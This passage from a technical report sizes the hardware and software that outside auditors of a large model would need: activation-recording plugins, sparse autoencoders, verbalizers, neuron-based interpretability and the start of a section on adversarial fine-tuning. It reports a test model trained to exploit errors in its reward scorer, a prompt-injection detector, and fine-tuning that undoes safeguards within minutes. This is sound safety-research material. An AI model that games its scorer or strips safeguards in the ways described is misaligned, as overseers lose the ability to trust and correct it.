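Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026) is a plugin for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute. It came out in April 2026 and lets each request carry its own instructions for reading or changing activations:

1. The researcher sends a prompt together with a list of layers to record, or a steering vector with its strength, its layers and, if needed, the token positions where it applies. The plugin picks out these instructions, installs its hooks if they aren't there yet, and sends the vector to the processes that run the GPUs.
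2. vLLM combines the request with others into one batch. The plugin looks up in vLLM's own records where each request's tokens begin and end.
3. If the request asks for steering, the hook adds the vector to that request's tokens and leaves the rest alone. Every GPU that shares the layer makes the same change.
4. If the request asks for a recording, only the first GPU in the group copies the activations, because after the GPUs have added up their results they all hold the same numbers. The plugin moves the copy to the server's ordinary memory and compresses it without loss.
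5. When the reply is complete, the plugin collects the recordings, cuts off surplus tokens (vLLM sometimes runs a little ahead), and returns them with the text.

Suppose three requests contribute 300, 500 and 200 tokens to a batch. The activations at one layer of the reference model then form a table of 1,000 rows and 7,168 columns. If only the second request uses steering, the hook adds the steering vector to rows 301 to 800, and the outputs for the other two requests don't change.

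Per-request hooks can greatly reduce the cost of a facility. If twelve researchers each needed a private copy of the reference model at 4 bits, they would occupy 192 H100s. With the hooks, they can share one copy on 16 H100s, as long as they are all studying the same version of the model and don't mind some waiting.

The plugin also lets a researcher question a model and inspect its internals at the same time. Its documentation gives an example using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. The researcher inserts a recorded activation at one layer and one token position, switches on the oracle's LoRA adapter, and asks about the activation. The plugin works with Inspect, the institute's testing framework, so a researcher can add a lie-detection probe to an existing test as another way of scoring the replies.

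The plugin's main limitation is that it reads and changes only the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. A researcher who wants the output of a particular attention head or expert has to edit the source code. Cooney suggests that coding agents can do this easily enough, although in a secure facility someone would also have to check the new code.

### How fast the tools are

The institute's developers timed the plugin by running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations. They used a cluster with four H100s per server. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

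| Model | Parameters | H100s | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5, at 8 bits | 745 billion | 20 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The Kimi K2.5 result is the most relevant because that model has the same shape as the reference model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so the developers can't have used 16-bit weights. The probe evaluation took under five minutes, which is quick enough for a researcher to try many ideas in a day. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens (a guess), the 2-operation rule gives a theoretical minimum of about 0.016 GPU-hours, roughly one-seventieth of what the evaluation used. On small jobs, most of the time probably goes to generating replies token by token and moving data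 between machines.

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with older tools by generating 1,000 replies on a single GPU and recording one layer for every token. They used OPT-30B, an old model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than ordinary hooks in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for open models, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM with no recording. The developers tested their own tool on the cluster they had tuned it for and mostly used the other tools' default settings, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other hardware.

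The figure for nnsight is also out of date. The developers tested version 0.6.3 and noted that a forthcoming version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four. By late November 2026, nnsight had reached version 0.8.4. Anyone choosing between the two should rerun the comparison on the model they plan to study.

### What each tool can do

*nnsight*, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, is much more flexible than vLLM-Lens. This matters more than speed when a faster tool can't access the values a researcher needs. The researcher writes ordinary Python that refers to any value inside the model, such as a layer's output or an attention pattern, and nnsight runs the code when the model computes that value. The same code can read a value, replace it, skip a module or request gradients. The library can also send the job to a remote service that hosts large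 models, but an air-gapped facility would have to run the model itself.

TransformerLens provides a named hook for nearly every intermediate value in a model, which makes it convenient for detailed work on small models. The institute's developers found that tools of this kind either didn't support the largest models or were too slow on them.

IBM has built another plugin for vLLM. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) described version 1 in November in *vLLM Hook v1*. This version makes recording and steering part of the replayed sequence of GPU operations, so the engine can keep using its fast mode. Ko and colleagues call the slowdown small but give no figure. The researcher uses a configuration file to specify what to record. Besides layer outputs, the plugin can record queries and keys, the numbers a model uses to compute how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. One example uses queries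 and keys to detect prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant to hijack the model. The plugin gives a warning if certain attention heads attend too little to the original instructions.

vLLM can also export activations without a plugin. IBM compared this built-in method with its own in the documentation of *vLLM.hook*. The numbers were equivalent, but the built-in method has to load a second, smaller model that normally serves to speed up writing, and this takes memory away from the cache. IBM's plugin was also considerably faster when the researcher wanted only the last token of each prompt.

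All three vLLM tools require that vLLM can run the model. This is rarely a problem with open models, since the vLLM team often adds support on the day of release, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, according to vLLM's *All Posts*. A closed model may have an unpublished design that only the developer's own software can run. The developer would then have to add the model to vLLM inside the facility or build similar hooks into its own software, and either could take longer than the research.

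In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, a university group (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) split models with up to 70 billion parameters across four Nvidia A6000s, cheaper GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. They used the logit lens, which shows what word the model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Their tool saves the activations during a single run and converts them to words at the end, whereas an older tool ran the model again for every layer. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the speed from 0.6 to 25 tokens per second, a roughly 41-fold increase.

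The basic idea is sound, but the measurements should be treated with caution. The caption of one results table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured ones. Another table gives steering results for layers 35 and 62 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has only 32 layers. The 41-fold gain is measured against an unusually slow method, so it can't be compared with the ratios for vLLM-Lens.

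| Tool | Can read | Can change | Gradients | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vLLM-lens* | Residual stream | Residual stream | No | About 20% slower than plain vLLM on one GPU |
| *nnsight* | Any internal value | Any internal value | Yes, outside vLLM | Close to vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional test of its vLLM version |
| TransformerLens | Nearly all intermediate values | The same | Yes | About 45 times slower than vLLM-Lens on one GPU |
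| vLLM Hook, by Ko and colleagues | Layer outputs, queries and keys | Layer outputs | No | "Small" slowdown |
| The system of Desai and colleagues | Attention, feed-forward and layer outputs | Attention outputs | No | About 20 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model |

A facility should probably install at least two of these tools. vLLM-Lens or vLLM Hook can routinely run probes over thousands of conversations. nnsight is better for exploring, when researchers don't yet know which activations matter. GPUs that encrypt their memory would slow all of these tools down further.

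### How much data the activations take up

Each layer of the reference model produces 7,168 numbers per token. At 16 bits that makes

7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token per layer,

and 14,336 × 61 ≈ 0.87 MB per token over all layers. A million tokens, roughly ten novels, therefore produce about 0.87 TB of activations, although the text itself takes up only a few megabytes. A billion tokens would produce 874 TB.

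The total grows quickly if a researcher records more than the layer outputs. Desai and colleagues record three sets of numbers per layer, which triples the total. Recording the logit lens's score for every possible next token would take far more space, because Kimi models have a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, about 22 times the width. The size of attention patterns grows with the square of the text's length. With 64 attention heads per layer, as in Kimi K2, the patterns for one text of 4,000 tokens take up about 62 GB, compared with 3.5 GB for the layer outputs. This is a good reason to save queries and keys, as vLLM Hook does, and compute only the patterns of interest.

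Disk write speed can become a problem before disk space does. At the assumed 400 trillion operations per second, 16 H100s read 100,000 tokens per second. Recording every layer would produce 87 GB per second, which would require a large array of fast drives. Recording one layer would produce 1.4 GB per second, which a single good drive can handle. The server's ordinary memory is another limit, because vLLM-Lens keeps each recording there until the reply is complete. Recording every layer for a hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens each would produce 700 GB before compression.

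Most experiments need only a small part of this. Consider a lie-detection probe trained on 3,000 replies of 300 tokens each:

| What the researcher saves | Data |
|---|---|
| Every token at all 61 layers | 787 GB |
| Every token at one layer | 12.9 GB |
| The last token of each reply at one layer | 43 MB |

It therefore helps to choose the layers in advance. A researcher can record all 61 layers for a small sample, train a probe on each, and keep the one or two layers whose probes work best. A sample of 10,000 tokens takes up only 8.7 GB. The final test should use different conversations, because the best of 61 probes will look better on the sample than it really is. A finished probe can run during the conversation, so the researcher need only save its score, which takes up a few bytes.

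For many projects, it makes more sense to save the transcripts and run them through the model again than to store a terabyte of activations in case someone needs them. Rerunning a transcript is faster than generating it, because the model can read all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. Reading a million tokens takes as little as 160 GPU-seconds on the reference model. The recomputed activations may differ from the originals by small rounding errors, and the second run has to repeat any steering exactly.

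For a small team, 20 TB of fast storage would be plenty, in addition to the space needed for the model itself. It can hold activations from all layers for 23 million tokens, or from one layer for 1.4 billion.

### What gradients add

The training rule counts 4 operations per active parameter for the backward pass through the layers, 2 for gradients of the activations and 2 for gradients of the weights. A researcher who only wants to know which part of a prompt led to an answer can skip the gradients for the weights.

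The backward pass also needs values from the forward pass that ordinary use of the model discards. Keeping only the output of each layer takes 0.87 MB per token, or 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. Keeping all the intermediate values takes very roughly 15 times as much, or about 100 GB. The usual compromise is to keep the layer outputs and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds another 2 operations.

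| Task | GPU-hours per billion tokens | With recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Running forwards only | 44 | – |
| Gradients for inputs or activations | 89 | 133 |
| Gradients for all the weights | 133 | 178 |

Storing a gradient for every weight at 16 bits takes another 2 TB, as much as the model itself. Holding both takes 56 H100s, again assuming that a tenth of each GPU is reserved for working space and that GPUs come in whole servers of eight. Researchers can avoid most of this extra memory by computing gradients for only a few layers, or by discarding each layer's gradients after using them. Gradients for the inputs alone fit easily on the GPUs that hold the model.

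Software may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. vLLM only runs models forwards, and its fast routines for 4-bit and 8-bit weights generally can't compute gradients. Researchers who need gradients have to load the model in other software, such as nnsight with Hugging Face Transformers, which the institute's developers say is around ten times slower than vLLM for ordinary runs. Researchers may also have to convert the weights to 16 bits, which would increase the number of H100s the reference model needs from 16 to 32.

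In a mixture-of-experts model, the router either sends a token to an expert or doesn't, and the gradient is calculated with that choice held fixed. If a small change to the input would send a token to different experts, the gradient gives a poor estimate of the change's effect. Researchers should check important results by making the change and running the model again.

### The largest open models of late 2026

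A trillion parameters is still a common size, and Mistral's newest large model has that many (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But the largest open models are now much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to Nvidia. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion, the same as Kimi K3. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

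The requirements do not all grow at the same rate:

| | Reference model | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2.0 TB | 5.6 TB | 2.8 |
| Minimum GPU-hours to read a billion tokens | 44 | 144 | 3.3 |
| Activations per token, all layers | 0.87 MB | 1.33 MB | 1.5 |

Activation data grows slowest because Kimi K3 has more layers than the reference model but the same width. A storage plan based on the reference model will therefore remain sufficient for longer than a GPU plan.

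At 4 bits, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Nvidia's published configurations for the model use 32 H200s, or 16 of the newer GB200s or GB300s. On 16 GB300s, the vLLM team measured 118 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, generating a million tokens one conversation at a time would take 38 GPU-hours, about 260 times the minimum for reading them on H100s. The team reached 370 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them. With this method, a tool that records activations has to discard those of every rejected token.

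Kimi K3 is also harder to write hooks for. Most models have a single residual stream that probes read and steering changes. In Kimi K3, each part of a layer receives a weighted mixture of up to eight stored results from earlier blocks of layers, plus the current partial sum, and the weights vary from token to token. Researchers have to decide which of these values to record. A steering vector added in one place may strongly affect some later layers and barely affect others.

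In some configurations, vLLM also divides this model's activations by token, so each GPU holds complete activations for only some of the tokens. A hook that copies from only the first GPU, as vLLM-Lens's does, would miss the other tokens' activations. Before a visiting team arrives, the facility's staff should run a short text through the model in the exact configuration the team will use, and compare the recorded activations with those from a slower, simpler set-up.

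## Training interpretability models and tracing circuits

A researcher can train a probe on a laptop, but other interpretability tools are large models that researchers must first train on the activations of the model under study. Training a full set for the reference model could take from under a hundred GPU-hours to more than two million. Since October 2026, researchers have debated whether they need to train such tools.

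### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single number in an activation rarely has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its input is the activation h of one token at one layer, which in the reference model is a list of 7,168 numbers. It computes

f = TopK(E·h + b) and ĥ = D·f + c.

The encoder E gives every feature a score, and TopK sets all but the highest scores (the top 100, say) to zero. The decoder D holds one vector for each feature and adds up the vectors of the active ones. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h, which takes a lot of text but no labels. The output for each token is a short list of active features and their strengths.

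*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example that one feature might respond to legal boilerplate and another to Python error messages. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model has to work out the labels by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

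Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in the model, but they don't show how the model computed them. Transcoders are meant to help with that. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP, a block that processes every token separately (in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are MLPs). A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, again using a small number of active features. Transcoders can imitate attention too. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trained separate transcoders for the queries, keys and values in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The query and key transcoders used only about 10 to 20 active features per token.

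In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then be one feature instead of ten, which makes circuits much simpler to read. However, each layer needs a separate decoder for itself and for every later layer, so a 61-layer model needs 1,891 decoders, compared with 61 for ordinary transcoders.

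### Models that describe activations

Trainers make an activation oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model to answer questions about an activation. They put the activation where a token's numbers would normally go and train the copy on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might take an activation from a conversation in which the user asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics and train the oracle to say that the assistant is presenting paradoxes.

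In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind at Anthropic and found them easy to mislead. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes made up answers with great confidence. The researchers attribute this partly to their simple training recipe, which used one narrow set of questions.

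Their main method does without questions, and has two parts. A verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training then goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, and the trainers fine-tune both parts on these. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense.
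2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and the trainers measure the squared distance from the original.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest distances, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

The finished versions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions.

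The reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, for Gemma 3 27B. The reference model has a similar number of active parameters, so training would take a similar amount of computation but far more memory. Training every weight of a model usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the verbalizer alone would need 16 TB, or more than 200 H100s. A visiting team would almost certainly have to train LoRA adapters instead. The tool is also slow to use, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical.

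### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is the chain of features through which a model gets from a particular input to a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to draw one, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Goodfire has since replicated the method with a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2. The test prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Tracing the circuit takes six steps:

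1. Run the prompt through the model, record the activations and attention patterns, and choose the outputs to explain, such as the most likely pairs of digits.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder. The transcoder's output is never exactly right, so add an error term to make up the difference. The combined model now gives the same answer as the original on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors at their recorded values. Between one feature and the next, everything is now linear.
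4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The contribution is the feature's strength times the change it causes per unit of strength. If a feature for "32" has a strength of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the input of a feature for "numbers above 32", the contribution is 0.6. One backward pass gives all the contributions to one target.
5. Remove the weak connections and group features that seem to mean the same thing.
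6. Switch off or strengthen some of the features in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is important because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way than the original model. Any computation in the error terms also stays unexplained. Because step 3 holds attention fixed, the graph shows what the model did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them. The query and key transcoders that nuppal trained are an attempt to explain this.

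Training the transcoders takes nearly all the compute, and drawing a graph with them afterwards takes little. For a 200-token prompt and 5,000 targets, the backward passes through the reference model need less than three GPU-minutes of arithmetic. Real runs will be slower, and a researcher may spend days interpreting the graph.

### What a million features cost

Consider a sparse autoencoder with 1 million features for one layer of the reference model. The encoder and decoder each have 7,168 × 1 million numbers, which makes 14.3 billion parameters in total. With the 6-operation rule for training and 8 billion tokens of text, it needs

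6 × 14.3 billion × 8 billion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about 480 GPU-hours. All 61 layers take about 29,000 GPU-hours. Running the model once to produce the activations adds only 360. With 64 GPUs, the whole job would take about 19 days.

The activations take up 115 TB per layer, or 7 PB for all 61. The 20 TB of storage that is plenty for a small team working with probes would hold only a sixth of one layer. The team can instead send the activations straight from the model to the autoencoder and then discard them. The trainer still needs a buffer of at most a few terabytes to mix activations from many texts, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

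Recomputing is the better choice for all 61 layers if the facility trains several at a time. Of the reliable methods that chanind-goodfire tested, the one that needed the least GPU memory used about 10 bytes per parameter. At that rate, all 61 autoencoders together would need almost 9 TB, far more than 64 H100s have. Ten would need about 1.4 TB, or 20 H100s, which leaves enough GPUs for the model. Seven runs of the model would then cover all the layers and take about 2,500 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the GPU-hours needed for training. Training one layer at a time would take up to 61 runs and 22,000 GPU-hours.

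Storing the activations is often worthwhile for a single layer. Running the model takes up to three quarters as much compute as training the autoencoder, and teams usually train several versions with different settings. If they have 115 TB of disk space to store the activations, they need to run the model only once.

The estimate depends heavily on a few choices. The table gives GPU-hours for training alone, without running the model.

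| Assumption | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million features, 8 billion tokens | 480 | 29,000 |
| The same, at speeds measured on one H100 | 820–1,300 | 50,000–80,000 |
| The same, skipping all arithmetic on inactive features | 80 | 4,900 |
| 32,768 features, 500 million tokens | 1 | 60 |
| 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 38,000 | 2.3 million |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 million features per layer, 8 billion tokens | – | 470,000 |

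The measured speeds come from chanind-goodfire, who trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small model with a width of 2,304. The H100 performed about 146 trillion useful operations per second with a million features and 234 trillion with a quarter of a million, compared with the 400 trillion assumed here. Training might be more efficient with larger batches and a wider model. Skipping inactive features requires specialised code but can save up to five sixths of the arithmetic, because only the encoder's forward pass has to include every feature.

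In chanind-goodfire's tests, increasing an autoencoder's size from 32,768 to 524,288 features, or its training data from 114 million to 909 million tokens, made almost no difference to how well a handful of its features could identify the topic or other properties of a text. Scores stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing, while a probe on the raw activations reached 0.926. The tests covered only one layer of one small model, and a benchmark of 113 common tasks may miss the rare concepts that large autoencoders are supposed to capture. Still, a team could train a small autoencoder in an afternoon and find out whether it helps before committing hundreds of GPU-hours to a large one.

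### What published projects used

Published projects are about as large as the worked example suggests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and those with a million features were trained on 16 billion, twice as many as in the example. The team stored about 20 PB of activations and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 44,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covered the Gemma 3 models and added transcoders. It used about 110 PB of storage, and the trained tools have over 1 trillion parameters in total, close to the 875 billion in the example.

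Two projects from 2024 trained very large dictionaries instead of covering many layers. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which suggests that adding features can waste a lot of compute.

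Public examples for models above 500 billion parameters are rare. The best known are two sparse autoencoders that Goodfire trained in 2025 on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. No one has published a set covering every layer of a model this large, so the estimate of 29,000 GPU-hours is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

### Whether the spending is necessary

Large sets of autoencoders have not yet proved useful in audits, and they were of little help in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent various tools to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew about these errors. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting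 a scoring error. The verbalizer helped even when the agent had no access to the training data, but only if the verbalizer read the right layer. Descriptions from verbalizers trained on a later layer included the habits but not their cause.

The teams that built many of these tools have also changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team used to aim to break a whole model down into understandable parts and now gives more attention to monitoring models' unspoken reasoning and finding the causes of bad behaviour. These changes make a complete set of transcoders harder to justify as a standard part of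 a facility.

Another reason to hesitate before training an autoencoder is that the model's own neurons may do the same job without any further training. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, much as an autoencoder's feature does. Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image model, for instance, responded to both cats and cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

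In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of these halves had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how many weak activations one counts.

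The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An AI agent also wrote a short description of each neuron it studied. Using the description, another model could tell a text that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy, though random texts make this a fairly easy test. In the harder test of simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token, the descriptions recovered 73% of what was achievable.

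Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied how neurons affect a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it promoted the word "John". Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

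Neurons also do reasonably well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features. They used gradients to trace circuits directly through the neurons. A facility using this approach needs the model and gradients, but no transcoders.

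Critics doubt that this makes large models understandable. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but the number of neurons kept growing. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out the shared expert. With it included, their model needed 12% of its active neurons, even when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together to find the most economical selection.

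If its experts are the same shape as Kimi K2's, the reference model has about 47 million neurons, of which 1.1 million are in use for any one token. At 12% of those, a researcher would have about 135,000 to consider. Nobody can read that many, although the circuit behind a particular answer may involve far fewer. If an AI agent the size of the reference model spent 10,000 tokens on each neuron, describing all 47 million would take at least 21,000 GPU-hours. Describing a million autoencoder features per layer would take even more computing power, and the autoencoders would also have to be trained. With either method, it makes sense to describe only the neurons or features that appear in a circuit.

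The neuron results are recent, and most come from small or medium-sized open models. Cammarata reports similar findings for Kimi K3, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether the results apply to closed models with unpublished designs. Even so, they are strong enough that a visiting team should now try neurons first, then a small autoencoder on one or two layers. The team should train a full set of autoencoders only if both fail and it has a specific question it could use the full set to answer.

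### What a developer could supply ready-made

The developer may already have trained some of these tools for its own audits. Anthropic, for instance, used verbalizers to study Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Supplying them would save visitors weeks of work, and most would take up little space next to the model. These are the sizes for the reference model at 16 bits:

| Tool | Size |
|---|---|
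| Jacobian lens, all layers | 6 GB |
| Sparse autoencoder with 1 million features, one layer | 29 GB |
| The same, or ordinary transcoders, for all layers | 1.7 TB |
| Verbalizer and reconstructor, fully trained | about 3 TB |
| Cross-layer transcoder with 1 million features per layer | 28 TB |

The Jacobian lens takes the least storage of these. It uses one matrix per layer to convert the activations of a middle layer into the concepts the model is representing there. The matrix is an average, over many tokens, of how small changes at that layer affect the later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that leaves out the noisiest cases, and have released the code and some finished lenses. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.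 For a closed model, only the developer or a visiting team can make a lens.

The developer should also supply names or descriptions for the features and neurons, and the texts that activate them most strongly. An earlier version of the model would also be useful. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

Tools made for one version of a model may still work on the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their verbalizers transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully. Visitors should test any tool they receive on activations from the exact version they are auditing, and ask which texts and layers the developer trained it on. They should also reserve enough GPU time to train at least one small tool of their own, since a developer's autoencoder could lack the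 feature they are looking for.

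## Fine-tuning attacks and training to reveal hidden capabilities

To answer some safety questions, researchers have to train the model under study further, whereas autoencoders and verbalizers leave it unchanged. Further training can take eight times as much memory as running the model, and it creates a new model that may be more dangerous than the original.

Safety researchers fine-tune models for three reasons. They may want to know whether a model's safeguards survive further training, since anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. They may want to estimate the most harm a thief or downstream user could do with the weights. Or they may suspect that the model has abilities it doesn't show in tests and use training to reveal them.

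According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training can undo current methods of making safeguards tamper-resistant. AISI calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before a developer publishes a model's weights. The same test is useful for closed models, because a developer's request filters and account bans would not stop a thief who has the weights.

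### Training every weight

Most developers train language models with an optimizer called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. A weight therefore moves much more slowly when its gradient keeps changing sign than when the sign stays the same. Adam also needs a more precise copy of each weight, because many of the changes are too small to register in 16 bits.

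| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| The average m, at 32 bits | 4 |
| The average v, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

*LoRAFusion* (2025), a paper on faster fine-tuning, uses the same total. For the reference model, this is 16 TB, which fills 200 GPUs of 80 GB before activations. With a tenth of each GPU set aside for working space, the minimum is 224 GPUs. Activations add fairly little, since storing the layer outputs for 64 texts of 4,000 tokens each takes another 0.2 TB.

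Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, gives a similar figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same shape as the reference model. Training all its weights with reinforcement learning takes at least 288 older GPUs (80 GB A100s), with 256 for training and 32 for generating the answers to train on.

A facility would be buying most of the 224 GPUs for their memory, because fine-tuning takes little computation. Training the reference model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.3 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, or 20 seconds on all 224 GPUs, which is less time than loading the model would take.

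It can avoid some of this by keeping part of the data in the servers' ordinary memory. Applied Compute, an AI company, does this when it trains Kimi K3. The GPUs hold the 16-bit weights, and ordinary memory holds the precise copy of the weights, the gradients and Adam's averages, which the company stores at 16 bits. The same arrangement for the reference model would need 2 TB on the GPUs and 12 TB in ordinary memory. In principle, eight servers, each with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory, could hold this. Training would be slower because each step moves terabytes between the two kinds of memory.

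### Training an adapter instead

LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

The rank r is the smaller dimension of A and B, and α is a constant that scales the correction. In Kimi K2, a typical expert matrix has 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 14.7 million. At rank 32, A and B together have 32 × (7,168 + 2,048) weights, or about 295,000. Only the weights in A and B need gradients and Adam's averages.

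Jiang estimates that a rank-32 adapter for all of Kimi K2 would have 32 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapter would need 0.5 TB of memory, on top of 2 TB for the fixed weights. With some room for activations, training an adapter on the reference model would take about 40 H100s, compared with 32 to run the model at 16 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also found that LoRA training needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

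Adapters also suit a shared facility because one server can hold a single copy of the model with many adapters and apply a different adapter to each request. Several researchers can then test their own modified versions without needing separate GPUs.

### Reinforcement learning

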